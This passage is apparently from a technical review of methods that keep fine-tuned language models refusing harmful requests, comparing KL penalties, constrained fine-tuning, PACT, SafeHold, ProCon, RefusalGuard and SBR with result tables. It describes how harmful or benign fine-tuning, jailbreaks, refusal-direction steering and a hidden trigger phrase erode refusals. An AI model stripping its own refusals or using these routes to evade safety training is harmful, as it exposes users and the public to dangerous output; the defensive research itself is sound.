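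The size of the penalty is also a poor guide to the size of its gradient. Suppose there are two outcomes, and the reference and tuned models refuse with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The gradient with respect to the tuned model's log-odds of refusing is $q-p$ for the reference-to-tuned penalty and $q(1-q)\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$ for the tuned-to-reference penalty. With $p=0.95$, the gradients have similar sizes at $q=0.30$, 0.65 and 0.80 respectively, but at $q=0.01$ they are 0.94 and 0.07. A tuned-to-reference penalty can therefore discourage a model from starting to answer harmful prompts, but does little to restore refusals that have almost vanished.

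Both directions treat the reference model as correct. They penalise a tuned model even if it refuses more often than the reference model or only switches to a politer refusal. If the reference model answers some harmful prompts, the penalty also preserves those answers.

### Getting the reference probabilities

With LoRA, the reference probabilities can be computed without a second copy of the model in memory. The program runs the safety inputs through the model with the adapter (the trained correction $BA$) switched on, then again with it off to get the reference probabilities. The second pass needs no gradients. Updating all the weights instead requires keeping a separate frozen copy or storing its outputs beforehand.

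Stored outputs work whenever the prompts and response texts are fixed, but they take up space. For 1,000 prompts with 40-token refusals and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the full distributions contain about 5 billion numbers, or 10 gigabytes at two bytes each. For a large safety set, the second pass may well be simpler.

When the inputs are harmful prompts, the stored responses matter too, because each comparison depends on the preceding text. *Learning to Stay Safe* has the original model write the refusals before fine-tuning starts. If a response is clearly not a refusal, the program prompts the model once more with a stricter instruction. The method also adapts the weight of its KL term during training.

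A KL penalty can also protect helpfulness. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political prompts, using cross-entropy on written refusals to those prompts and forward KL to the frozen reference model on benign ones. The KL term limits how far refusal spreads to harmless requests.

### Constrained fine-tuning: limits on the opening tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful prompts, and 96.1% of its responses began with one of two stock refusal phrases. They then made the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, begin its responses with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Pretraining on ordinary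 text already makes a model likely to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening.

Fine-tuning does most of its damage to safety at the first few tokens of a response. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest at these tokens, and six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. Benign data also produced large gradients there. The researchers suggest this is because chat models tend to open helpful responses with a stock phrase of agreement, whereas task examples often go straight to the answer. Training a model out of that habit may also disturb how it opens refusals.

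Their remedy, constrained fine-tuning, replaces the task loss on each of the customer's examples with

$$-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The inputs are the customer's prompts and responses, so the method uses no harmful prompts of its own. It also has no separate penalty term or $\lambda$. The constants $\beta_t$ set the strength of the constraint at each position. Qi and colleagues derive the formula from a reinforcement-learning objective that rewards fitting the data and subtracts $\beta_t$ times a KL divergence from tuned model to reference model.

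When $\beta_t$ is small, the loss behaves like ordinary cross-entropy. When $\beta_t$ is large, the loss approaches twice the amount by which the target token's log-probability falls below its value in the reference model, or zero if it does not fall below. Making the token more likely than it was in the reference model then barely reduces the loss.

The gradient shows how this works during training. At each position it equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a weight. If $\rho_t=p_\theta(y_t)/p_{\text{ref}}(y_t)$ is the factor by which the target token has become more likely, the weight simplifies to

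$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\beta_t}}.$$

Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. The constraint is therefore tightest just after the first token. These are the resulting weights:

| Target token's probability relative to the reference | First token | Tokens 2 to 5 | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
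| 2 times | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 10 times | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 100 times | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.77 |

This makes the constraint selective without any labels. If a token has a reference probability of 0.5, its probability can at most double, so the model can still learn it. The opening of a harmful answer may have a reference probability of 0.001, and the training signal for it has nearly gone by the time the model's probability for it reaches 0.01. The same limit applies to a legitimate task that needs an unusual opening.

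On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had an attack success rate of 1.5% before fine-tuning, the results were good. The task score is answer accuracy for mathematics and a measure of word overlap for the other two tasks:

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success, ordinary (%) | Attack success, constrained (%) | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | – | – |
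| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The uneven $\beta_t$ was necessary. Setting it to 0.1 at every position gave an attack success rate of 86.2% after harmful fine-tuning. Setting it to 2 at every position lowered that rate to 0.5%, but accuracy in mathematics fell to 2.1%. A strong penalty on just a few opening tokens gave most of the protection and left the rest of the response free to change.

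Much of the benefit on benign data came from learning-rate warm-up. At the start of training $\rho_t=1$ and every weight is 1, so the first steps are identical to ordinary fine-tuning and can break refusals before the constraint takes effect. Qi and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. On the dialogue summaries, this warm-up alone reduced the attack success rate of ordinary fine-tuning from 23.4% to 3.8%, while the constraint without warm-up left it at 23.1%. On the database queries, either one was enough. On harmful data, warm-up alone did nothing, but adding it to the constraint reduced the rate from 29.1% to 4.6%. A provider worried mainly about benign fine-tuning should probably try warm-up before more complex methods.

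The method has done worse on newer models. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* includes it as a baseline, with 10% harmful data. After fine-tuning on GSM8K with this method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 80.0% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a public test set, compared with 94.5% after plain fine-tuning and 7.0% before fine-tuning. Its mathematics accuracy was 55.95%, slightly below its starting accuracy, whereas plain fine-tuning reached 81.65%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned the task but still answered 78.5% of the harmful prompts. Researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own, and this comparison used LoRA and different harmful data. Even so, it shows that the Llama-2 results do not automatically carry over to other models.

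### PACT: penalising only safety-related tokens

PACT, the method in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, adds a KL term to the ordinary task loss. The term applies only to a short list of tokens that safety training made more likely, whereas constrained fine-tuning treats certain positions differently from the rest.

To build the list, the researchers gave harmful prompts to a safety-trained model and recorded its responses. At each position in a response, they took the probability the safety-trained model gave each token in the vocabulary and subtracted the probability its pretrained version gave the same token. Each token's score $d(v)$ is the average of these differences over all positions and prompts, and PACT keeps the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also "or" and a comma. Each model family needs its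 own list.

The method thus uses harmful prompts only once, to choose the tokens. During fine-tuning, it computes the penalty at the response positions of the customer's own examples, as constrained fine-tuning does.

In an experiment on the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, making all 50 of these tokens more likely lowered the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the 50 tokens entirely raised the rate only from 33.5% to 41.5%. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* interprets these results as showing strong dependence on a few tokens, but more than half of the responses were still safe without them. The tokens seem sufficient to produce refusals, but it is much less clear that they are necessary.

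The penalty multiplies each listed token's reference probability by its score, rescales the results to sum to one, and measures the KL divergence from that distribution to the tuned model's distribution over the same tokens. Because the scores apply only to the reference side, the divergence can be above zero before training has changed the model. For example, if two listed tokens are equally likely in both models and one has three times the score of the other, the target is 0.75 and 0.25, the tuned model has 0.5 and 0.5, and the divergence is 0.13. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, PACT can therefore affect the first training step.

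The penalty may also depend only on the proportions among the 50 tokens, because the notation suggests that the program rescales the tuned model's probabilities over the list as well. In that case, making all 50 tokens a hundred times less likely would not increase the penalty.

Computing the penalty on the customer's data causes another problem when those data are harmful. Later in a harmful answer, the reference model has the beginning of that answer as context, which weakens its own tendency to refuse. PACT therefore runs the reference model a second time on the response so far, without the customer's prompt, and mixes the two sets of outputs.

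The share given to the no-prompt output at position $t$ is $c_t=\sigma(I_{\text{tuned}}-I_{\text{no-prompt}})$. Each $I$ is the fraction of listed tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability on the list, so a high value means the probability is widely spread. This is meant to rely on the no-prompt output mainly when the tuned model looks uncertain. But both fractions lie between 0 and 1, so $c_t$ lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The mix therefore can't move far from half and half, except later in the response, when the no-prompt share fades.

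The researchers added the parts one at a time while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AG News, a news-classification task, with 10% harmful data. StrongREJECT is another public set of harmful prompts:

| Penalty | Task accuracy (%) | Attack success, StrongREJECT (%) | Attack success, HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 83.7 | 95.0 |
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.3 | 36.7 | 73.0 |
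| + only the listed tokens | 88.5 | 25.9 | 69.0 |
| + scores as weights | 89.2 | 18.9 | 51.5 |
| + no-prompt reference | 88.7 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| + fading with position | 89.1 | 5.8 | 13.5 |

Restricting the KL term to the listed tokens helped only a little on HarmBench. The no-prompt reference made by far the biggest difference, reducing attack success by 41 points. It might work just as well with the full vocabulary, but the ablation did not include that combination. The evidence for the no-prompt reference is therefore stronger than the evidence for the idea in the paper's title.

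Overall, PACT protected refusals much better than constrained fine-tuning in these experiments. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with PACT reached 80.9% accuracy, less than a point below plain fine-tuning, with a HarmBench attack success rate of 29.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate was zero, below the original model's 9.5%. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* also compares PACT with adding 500 safe examples to AG News data. On the same Llama model, the attack success rate was 84.5% with the added examples and 1.0% with PACT. That baseline may be unusually weak, since Ham and colleagues had good results from mixing refusals into AG News data.

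Plain fine-tuning on clean AG News data did little damage for PACT to prevent. It raised HarmBench attack success from 7.0% to 8.0%, while fine-tuning with PACT lowered it to 6.0%. PACT also reduced task accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%. The evaluation did not measure over-refusal, a notable omission because PACT favours tokens such as "cannot".

The extra reference passes also increase training time and memory use. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training took 1,711 seconds and 34.0 gigabytes of memory with PACT, 1,590 seconds and 21.9 gigabytes with constrained fine-tuning, and 1,071 seconds and 18.7 gigabytes without a defence.

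### Refusals that turn into answers

Protecting the opening of a response helps only if a refusal follows. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, checked this on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for writing software, after fine-tuning it on harmful coding examples. They sorted 110 harmful test prompts by the probability that the model would open with a refusal, then examined the whole responses:

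| Probability of a refusal opening | Prompts | Refusal opening followed by harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Even when the coding model was almost certain to open with a refusal, more than two-thirds of its responses turned harmful. This seems to contradict the experiment by Qi and colleagues, in which a refusal phrase was enough to make a pretrained model safe. Harmful fine-tuning probably explains the difference. The pretrained model continued a refusal as ordinary text would, while the coding model had learned to produce harmful code and could do so even after an apology.

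A KL penalty on the first token cannot detect when a model starts to refuse but then complies. Suppose the tuned model has the same first-token probabilities as the reference model and opens with a refusal 95% of the time, but completes only 10 of every 32 refusals it starts. The penalty is zero, yet the model refuses in full only about 30% of the time. Tests that check only how responses begin can also miss this.

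Constrained fine-tuning is less exposed because it strongly constrains the first five tokens, but it constrains later tokens only weakly. To remedy this, Qi and colleagues suggested in the same paper training the model to return to a refusal after a response has begun badly. They trained it on 256 harmful prompts, together with ordinary instructions whose targets were the model's original answers. The resulting model lost less safety than the original when they fine-tuned it on benign data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it unsafe.

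### SafeHold: the first position and the whole refusal

Tian and colleagues designed SafeHold to protect both the opening of a response and the rest of it. Its safety set contains only eight harmful prompts, picked at random from the first 30 entries of AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions. All eight are paired with the same two-sentence refusal. The provider fixes these prompts in advance and uses them for every customer, whatever the customer uploads.

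Before training, the program switches the LoRA adapter off and stores the reference model's distribution $q_i$ at the first response position for each probe. At every training step it runs all eight probes through the tuned model, followed by the shared refusal $s$, and minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}+0.6\cdot\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid h_i)\,\Vert\,q_i\big)-1.0\cdot\frac{1}{8|s|}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(s_t\mid h_i,s_{<t}).$$

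The KL term is the divergence from the tuned model to the reference model, computed over the whole vocabulary at the first position only. The last term is the cross-entropy of the entire refusal, averaged over its tokens. Both terms are computed in one pass over the probes. The customer's data enter only through $L_{\text{task}}$, so both penalties use only the provider's harmful prompts.

The penalty was heavy even though it used only eight prompts. The experiments used one customer example per step, and the cross-entropy on the refusals had the same weight as the loss on that example. This corresponds to $\lambda=1$, compared with at most 0.1 in the experiments of Bianchi and colleagues. Over 600 steps, the model processed each of the eight prompts 600 times, or 4,800 refusals in all, and each of the 300 customer examples twice.

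Tian and colleagues tested five models of three to eight billion parameters that can write code. The customer data consisted entirely of harmful examples from general domains, which in an earlier test had damaged refusals of malicious coding requests even more than harmful coding examples did. A judge model rated each response from 1 to 5, and a median rating of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. These are averages over the five models, with attack success also averaged over three sets of malicious coding prompts:

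| | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Coding tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.0 | 4.3 | 42.0 |
| No defence | 95.1 | 59.0 | 38.2 |
| SafeHold | 23.1 | 2.7 | 48.4 |

Lisa, the strongest of five other defences on safety, had an attack success rate of 47.4%. No defence had a lower rate than SafeHold on any model or test set.

The model was also safer after SafeHold than before fine-tuning. A KL penalty alone should not cause that improvement, since it pulls the model back towards a reference that answered about half of these prompts. The written refusals probably account for it. They also explain why attack success fell from 36.3% after 300 steps to 23.1% after 600. The model had been trained on the harmful data twice by then, but it had also had twice as much training on refusals.

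Without a defence, the models answered nearly every harmful prompt but fully refused 59% of harmless ones, which is strange for models trained only to comply. Garbled or unrelated responses count as failed attacks, so a damaged model can look safe, although SafeHold's coding scores suggest that damage wasn't the main reason for its success. The customer's task was harmful, so those scores measure general coding ability, and the comparison doesn't establish how well an honest customer's model would learn its task under the penalty.

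Removing parts of the objective shows what each contributes:

| Penalty | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| KL at the first position only | 71.9 |
| KL plus cross-entropy on the first refusal token | 61.7 |
| Cross-entropy on the whole refusal only | 43.3 |
| KL plus cross-entropy on the whole refusal | 23.1 |

Protecting only the opening left most of the damage in place, as the responses that began with an apology suggest. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, adding cross-entropy on the first refusal token to the KL term raised average attack success from 28.5% to 79.2%. The rest of the refusal needs its own protection. The direction of the KL term may have further weakened the first-position penalty, since a tuned-to-reference penalty corrects the model only weakly once refusals have become rare. In these experiments, undefended fine-tuning reduced the probability of opening with a refusal to between 0.03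 and 0.07.

The last two rows may overstate how much the KL term adds. When Tian and colleagues kept the term at 0.6 and halved the weight on the written refusals, attack success averaged 48.5% across the five models. Doubling that weight gave 37.6%. Over-refusal rose from 2.7% to more than 13% in both cases. The original setting was best on both measures for all five models, with large losses on either side, which is unusual. The ablations used a single random seed, so repeated runs would be needed to tell how much of the advantage is due to chance.

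Tian and colleagues chose to penalise outputs partly because of what they found in the internal activations of models damaged by harmful fine-tuning. Three of these models answered 97% to 98% of the harmful prompts in one test set. Their later layers still encoded the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, since a simple classifier reading those layers could separate the two almost perfectly. However, across all five models, the direction that separates the two kinds of prompt had turned by an average of 54° from its position in the reference model. With SafeHold it turned by only 20°, although neither penalty acts directly on the internal activations.

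## Penalising changes in the model's internal states

SafeHold protected the model's internal activations only indirectly. Other methods penalise changes to those activations directly. They need harmful prompts to decide which activations to protect, and some need those prompts only before training begins.

### How researchers estimate a refusal direction

For each token in its input, a language model keeps a vector of numbers called the hidden state. In a typical eight-billion-parameter model, the vector has 4,096 entries. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds a contribution computed partly from the preceding tokens. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, then converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

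Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of these vectors that governs refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and recorded the hidden state $x^{(l)}$ at each layer $l$, at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the response. For the harmful set $\mathcal{H}$ and the harmless set $\mathcal{B}$, they subtracted one average from the other:

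$$r^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}x^{(l)}(h)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{B}}x^{(l)}(b),\qquad \hat r^{(l)}=\frac{r^{(l)}}{\lVert r^{(l)}\rVert}.$$

Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to single prompts and leaves the differences between the groups. This gives one candidate vector for each layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues used another 32 prompts of each kind to choose the vector that controlled refusal most strongly while disturbing other behaviour least. Adding this vector to the hidden states made chat models refuse even harmless instructions. The result held across 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

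The method has hardly changed since. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 450 harmless ones from Alpaca. The method doesn't require written refusals, but the model must already refuse the harmful prompts. The two sets of prompts should otherwise be similar, because any consistent difference in style or length also ends up in the vector.

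Even with well-matched prompts, the difference may mix the model's recognition of harm with its tendency to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguishes a harmfulness direction, measured at the last token of the instruction, from the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction to Llama 3's hidden states made it refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. On a specially constructed prompting task, however, the two had opposite effects. The distinction matters because a penalty that preserved only the recognition of harm would protect something that harmful fine-tuning seems to leave intact, judging by the classifiers of Tian and colleagues.

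### ProCon: one number per layer

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured how the refusal direction moves during benign fine-tuning. They trained three chat models, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, for ten epochs on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples. At several checkpoints, they re-estimated the direction and computed its cosine with the original, which is 1 for no change and 0 for a right angle. (The 54° turn that Tian and colleagues measured corresponds to 0.59.) The direction turned in all three models, most sharply during the first epoch. It always moved a lot in the layers near the output, though in Qwen2 it moved most in the middle layers.

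Their method, ProCon, tries to stop this drift. For each token $t$ of a target response, it penalises changes in the projection of the hidden state onto the original refusal direction:

$$L_{\text{safe}}=\sum_{l}\sum_{t}\left|\,\hat r^{(l)\top}x^{(l)}_{t,\theta}-\hat r^{(l)\top}x^{(l)}_{t,\text{ref}}\right|.$$

The projection is a single number, so the other 4,095 dimensions at each layer stay free for the task. The penalty grows linearly with the size of the change, so it pulls back on small deviations as strongly as on large ones.

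The refusal direction comes from harmful and harmless prompts, but the penalty applies to the customer's own examples, which are usually harmless. Keeping their projections fixed does not guarantee anything about harmful prompts. Du and colleagues observed that benign examples mostly lie on one side of the refusal direction, and they added 1,000 safety examples so that the penalty would act on both sides. The safety examples also train the model to refuse, as in Bianchi and colleagues' method.

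The other addition is a warm-up. A penalty weight of 0.1 or 0.2 throughout training left task performance intact but gave limited protection, while a weight of 1 or 2 protected better and held back the task. Du and colleagues therefore apply the strong penalty for a few epochs, when the direction moves fastest, and then fine-tune without any penalty. These are the attack success rates after benign fine-tuning, averaged over two sets of plain harmful prompts and four sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals:

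| Training | Llama 2 (%) | Llama 3 (%) | Qwen2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.1 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.2 | 71.3 | 69.1 |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8 | 62.7 | 36.3 |
| Strong penalty, then none | 20.5 | 37.9 | 33.5 |
| Light penalty, with safety examples | 17.0 | 12.5 | 21.2 |
| Strong penalty, then none, with safety examples | 12.9 | 9.2 | 17.6 |

Task accuracy never fell more than half a point below that of plain fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the full method reduced Llama 2's attack success rate from 51.4% to 9.5% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. With 100 harmful examples in the original training mix, the rate was 67.1% without a defence and 15.2% with the full method.

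How much of this is due to the projection penalty depends on the model. For Llama 2, safety examples alone brought the rate down to 35.3%, so the penalty adds something. For Llama 3, the light penalty alone achieved little, and adding safety examples made a large difference. Du and colleagues did not report results for safety examples without the penalty on that model, so refusals in the training data may account for most of the improvement.

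The attack success rate in these experiments also counts any response with a stock refusal phrase as safe, so it misses responses that refuse and then answer anyway. GPT-4o's ratings of the whole responses, from 1 to 5 where higher is less safe, are more reassuring. Llama 2's average rose from 1.20 to 3.33 after plain fine-tuning, but only to 1.44 with the full method.

Du and colleagues take the results as strong support for their view that drift of the refusal direction is a main cause of lost refusals. ProCon did reduce both the drift and the harm, but a penalty on hidden states restrains the weights in general. A control using a random direction instead of the refusal direction would show whether the choice of direction matters. The warm-up's success may also have a simpler explanation, since Qi and colleagues got much of the same benefit on benign data just by raising the learning rate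 gradually. Du and colleagues did not compare ProCon with that baseline. ProCon's warm-up also takes more compute than Qi and colleagues' method because it adds epochs to normal training. The Llama models needed about four extra epochs and Qwen2 about sixteen, or half as many with safety examples.

### RefusalGuard: a penalty on edits

*RefusalGuard* freezes the original weights and trains small modules that edit the hidden state at chosen layers and positions, $\tilde h=h+\Delta(h)$. The model learns the customer's task entirely through these edits.

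Before training, the program extracts several refusal directions per layer from the original model and arranges them as the columns of a matrix $B$, at right angles to one another and with length one. Their combinations with non-negative weights form what the paper calls a refusal cone. During training, the penalty on each edit is

$$\lVert BB^\top(\tilde h-h)\rVert^2,$$

averaged over the edited positions of the customer's examples. Multiplying by $BB^\top$ keeps the part of the edit that lies in the space spanned by the refusal directions and discards the rest. If an edit moves the hidden state by 3 units within that space and 10 units outside it, the penalty is 9. It would be 9 whether the movement weakened refusal or strengthened it, because the formula ignores the sign.

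The penalty does not apply to the 10 units outside the refusal directions, but they may not be harmless. Later layers process the edited state and can convert a change outside the refusal directions at layer 12 into a change along them at layer 20. The penalty at layer 20 would miss this because it compares the state just before and just after the edit at that layer, not with the state the original model would have had there. *RefusalGuard* cites earlier work showing that directions at right angles can still influence each other.

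RefusalGuard mostly preserved the model's refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on three benign datasets (school mathematics, medical questions and general instructions) raised the attack success rate on AdvBench to between 35% and 37%. With RefusalGuard the rate was between 3.5% and 4.8%, and task accuracy was about two points lower than with LoRA. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate was 70.5% with LoRA and 0.9% with RefusalGuard. The gap in accuracy was larger in that test, with RefusalGuard at 67.0% on GSM8K and LoRA at 76.0%.

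RefusalGuard trains different parameters from LoRA, so comparing the two does not fully isolate the effect of the penalty. A separate experiment kept the same edits and varied only the penalty weight. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 and then 0.5 reduced attack success from 41% to 12% and then 7%, but it also lowered the score on ordinary tasks from 78.1% to 77.2% and then 74.9%.

RefusalGuard's results on AdvBench seem inconsistent. After the harmful fine-tuning, fewer than 1% of its responses counted as successful attacks, yet 21% received a top or near-top rating for harmfulness. In the paper's safety tables, the attack success rate and the refusal rate always add up to one, so the paper appears to count any response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. Either the harmfulness ratings are unreliable or a fair number of responses contained both a refusal and harmful text. If the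 second explanation is right, the rates above make the model look safer than it is.

### Limits that still let refusals disappear

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Anchor* that many constraints inside the network protect less than they seem to. (This is a different group from the one behind the Earth Mover's Distance penalty.) Because a model has so many weights, they reason, training can satisfy a constraint and still lead to harmful answers by another route. They tested three kinds of constraint on Llama-3.1-8B and scored safety by the percentage of responses that the BeaverTails moderation model flags.

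In one test, they fine-tuned a model on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on the distance between its current and original weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73, while the distance fell only from 0.90 to 0.88. Ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews moved the weights further, to a distance of more than 2.

Penalising the drift in hidden states, averaged over all layers, gave similar results. The harmful score rose from 12 at step 120 to 59 at step 480, while the drift stayed at about 35. Benign fine-tuning again caused more drift than this.

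Lu and colleagues' argument about gradient direction concerns defences that block particular harmful directions in the space of weights. They confined each training run to a narrow, randomly chosen set of weight changes. The harmful score still exceeded 65 in all eight runs, and the resulting changes were almost at right angles to one another. If only a few directions were harmful, the random choices should nearly always have missed them. Lu and colleagues also prove that such a random restriction almost never rules out every step that lowers the harmful loss. The proof guarantees only that the loss can fall slightly, so the evidence that refusals disappear comes from the eight runs.

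The benign comparisons are the most convincing part. If learning to sort film reviews moves the weights by more than 2, and losing refusals takes less than 1, then no limit on total distance can allow the model to learn the task and also prevent it from losing refusals. A very tight limit can still preserve refusals, as Lisa's proximal term did without safety data, but it makes the model much worse at the task.

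The tests provide less evidence about narrower constraints, because none of them kept the refusal direction fixed, as ProCon does, or a whole refusal subspace. They also constrained one quantity at a time, whereas *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes constraining weights and activations together.

### Safety Bottleneck Regularization

Lu and colleagues conclude that the penalty should apply at the last point before the output, the hidden state $h$ after the final layer. The score of each token $v$ is $h^\top w_v$, where $w_v$ is the token's frozen output embedding. However the weights inside the network change, they can affect the next-token probabilities only by changing $h$. Lu and colleagues call this point a geometric bottleneck and their method Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR).

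The method has two stages. Before fine-tuning, the program runs the original model on a few harmful prompts $a_1,\dots,a_K$, called anchors, and stores the final hidden state at the last token of each. At every training step, it computes the task loss on a batch of the customer's data, runs all the anchors through the current model, and adds

$$\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert h_\theta(a_k)-h_{\text{ref}}(a_k)\rVert^2$$

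before updating the weights. The anchors need no written refusals, and the model does not generate any text. At two bytes per number, the stored states of eight anchors take up 64 kilobytes.

As with a KL penalty, the gradient is zero at the first step. After that, the gradient for each state is proportional to the state's distance from the stored one. Lu and colleagues use $\lambda=50$, which can't be compared with the weights in other methods because the units differ. Anyone reproducing the method should also check whether the code averages over dimensions, because Lu and colleagues call the loss a mean squared error but write it as a squared length, and for 4,096 dimensions these differ by a factor of 4,096.

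For the main test, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful (700 examples for AlpacaEval). They used eight anchors, with these results:

| Defence | Film reviews | News topics | School mathematics | General instructions | Average harmful score | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
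| Booster | 59.8 | 63.7 | 71.5 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| Vaccine | 61.4 | 61.5 | 64.3 | 62.9 | 62.5 | 73.3 |
| Lisa | 52.5 | 58.7 | 40.4 | 58.2 | 52.5 | 73.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 25.9 | 30.1 | 20.7 | 23.7 | 25.1 | 76.0 |
| SBR | 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 78.2 |

SBR was by far the safest method and did not reduce task performance. Its harmful score stayed low as the harmful share of the film-review data rose from 5% to 30%, averaging 6.4 on Llama, 6.1 on Qwen2.5-7B and 7.3 on Gemma-1.1-7B, with a worst single result of 10.3. In a longer test, the other defences passed a harmful score of 30 within ten epochs, whereas SBR remained effective for all 50. It also worked when the harmful examples taught the model to comply only after a hidden trigger phrase. On prompts with the trigger, its harmful score was 4.7, compared with 65.7 for plain fine-tuning.

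The penalty weight did not need fine adjustment. On the film reviews, Lu and colleagues found a weight of 5 too weak, while 10 already improved safety a great deal. Higher weights gave these results:

| $\lambda$ | Harmful score | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.8 | 94.6 |
| 50 | 5.8 | 94.2 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 93.8 |
| 200 | 4.1 | 92.9 |

The test set has 872 reviews, so the accuracy difference between weights of 50 and 100 is three reviews. At a weight of 200, the model classifies 15 fewer reviews correctly than with plain fine-tuning, which is still a small drop.

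These experiments provide no evidence about benign fine-tuning, because every dataset contained at least 5% harmful examples. They also did not measure over-refusal, although a penalty that keeps a model refusing harmful prompts could also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them.

### Why one anchor can be enough

A single anchor reduced the harmful score from 67.8 to about 6. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with randomly chosen anchors, so the result does not depend on finding an ideal prompt. They chose eight anchors because accuracy was highest with that number and training took only 1.07 times as long as without the penalty. With 16 or more, training took 1.18 to 1.39 times as long, with no matching benefit.

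They attribute the result to the similarity of harmful prompts. In the original model, the final hidden states of 100 unseen harmful prompts lay at an average distance of about 2.5 from an anchor, compared with 6.8 for 100 benign prompts. Holding the anchor in place should therefore hold nearby states in place too. However, the benign prompts were all film reviews, which differ from harmful questions in form and subject as well as in harmfulness. Harmless questions with alarming words would be a more informative comparison, and they are the prompts most at risk of over-refusal.

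Stronger support comes from an experiment in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026). In models that had stopped refusing after fine-tuning, the researchers replaced a hidden state with one that the original model had computed for a different prompt. At layer 27, a state from another harmful prompt restored refusals in 90% to 95% of cases, close to the best possible result, while a state from a benign prompt restored none. At the middle layers, a state from another harmful prompt restored only about half of the refusals. By the late layers, the hidden state therefore seems to carry a general refusal signal that depends little on the particular request, so one anchor could well be enough to preserve it.

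SBR's harmful score depended heavily on which layer was penalised. When Lu and colleagues moved the penalty to layer 2, the score was 76.8. At layer 30 it was 55.9, and it fell to 5.8 only at layer 32, the last. They suggest that the layers after the penalty rebuild the harmful response. Scale could also explain part of the difference. Hidden states usually grow larger with depth, so if $\lambda$ stayed at 50 throughout, the penalty was effectively weaker at the early layers.

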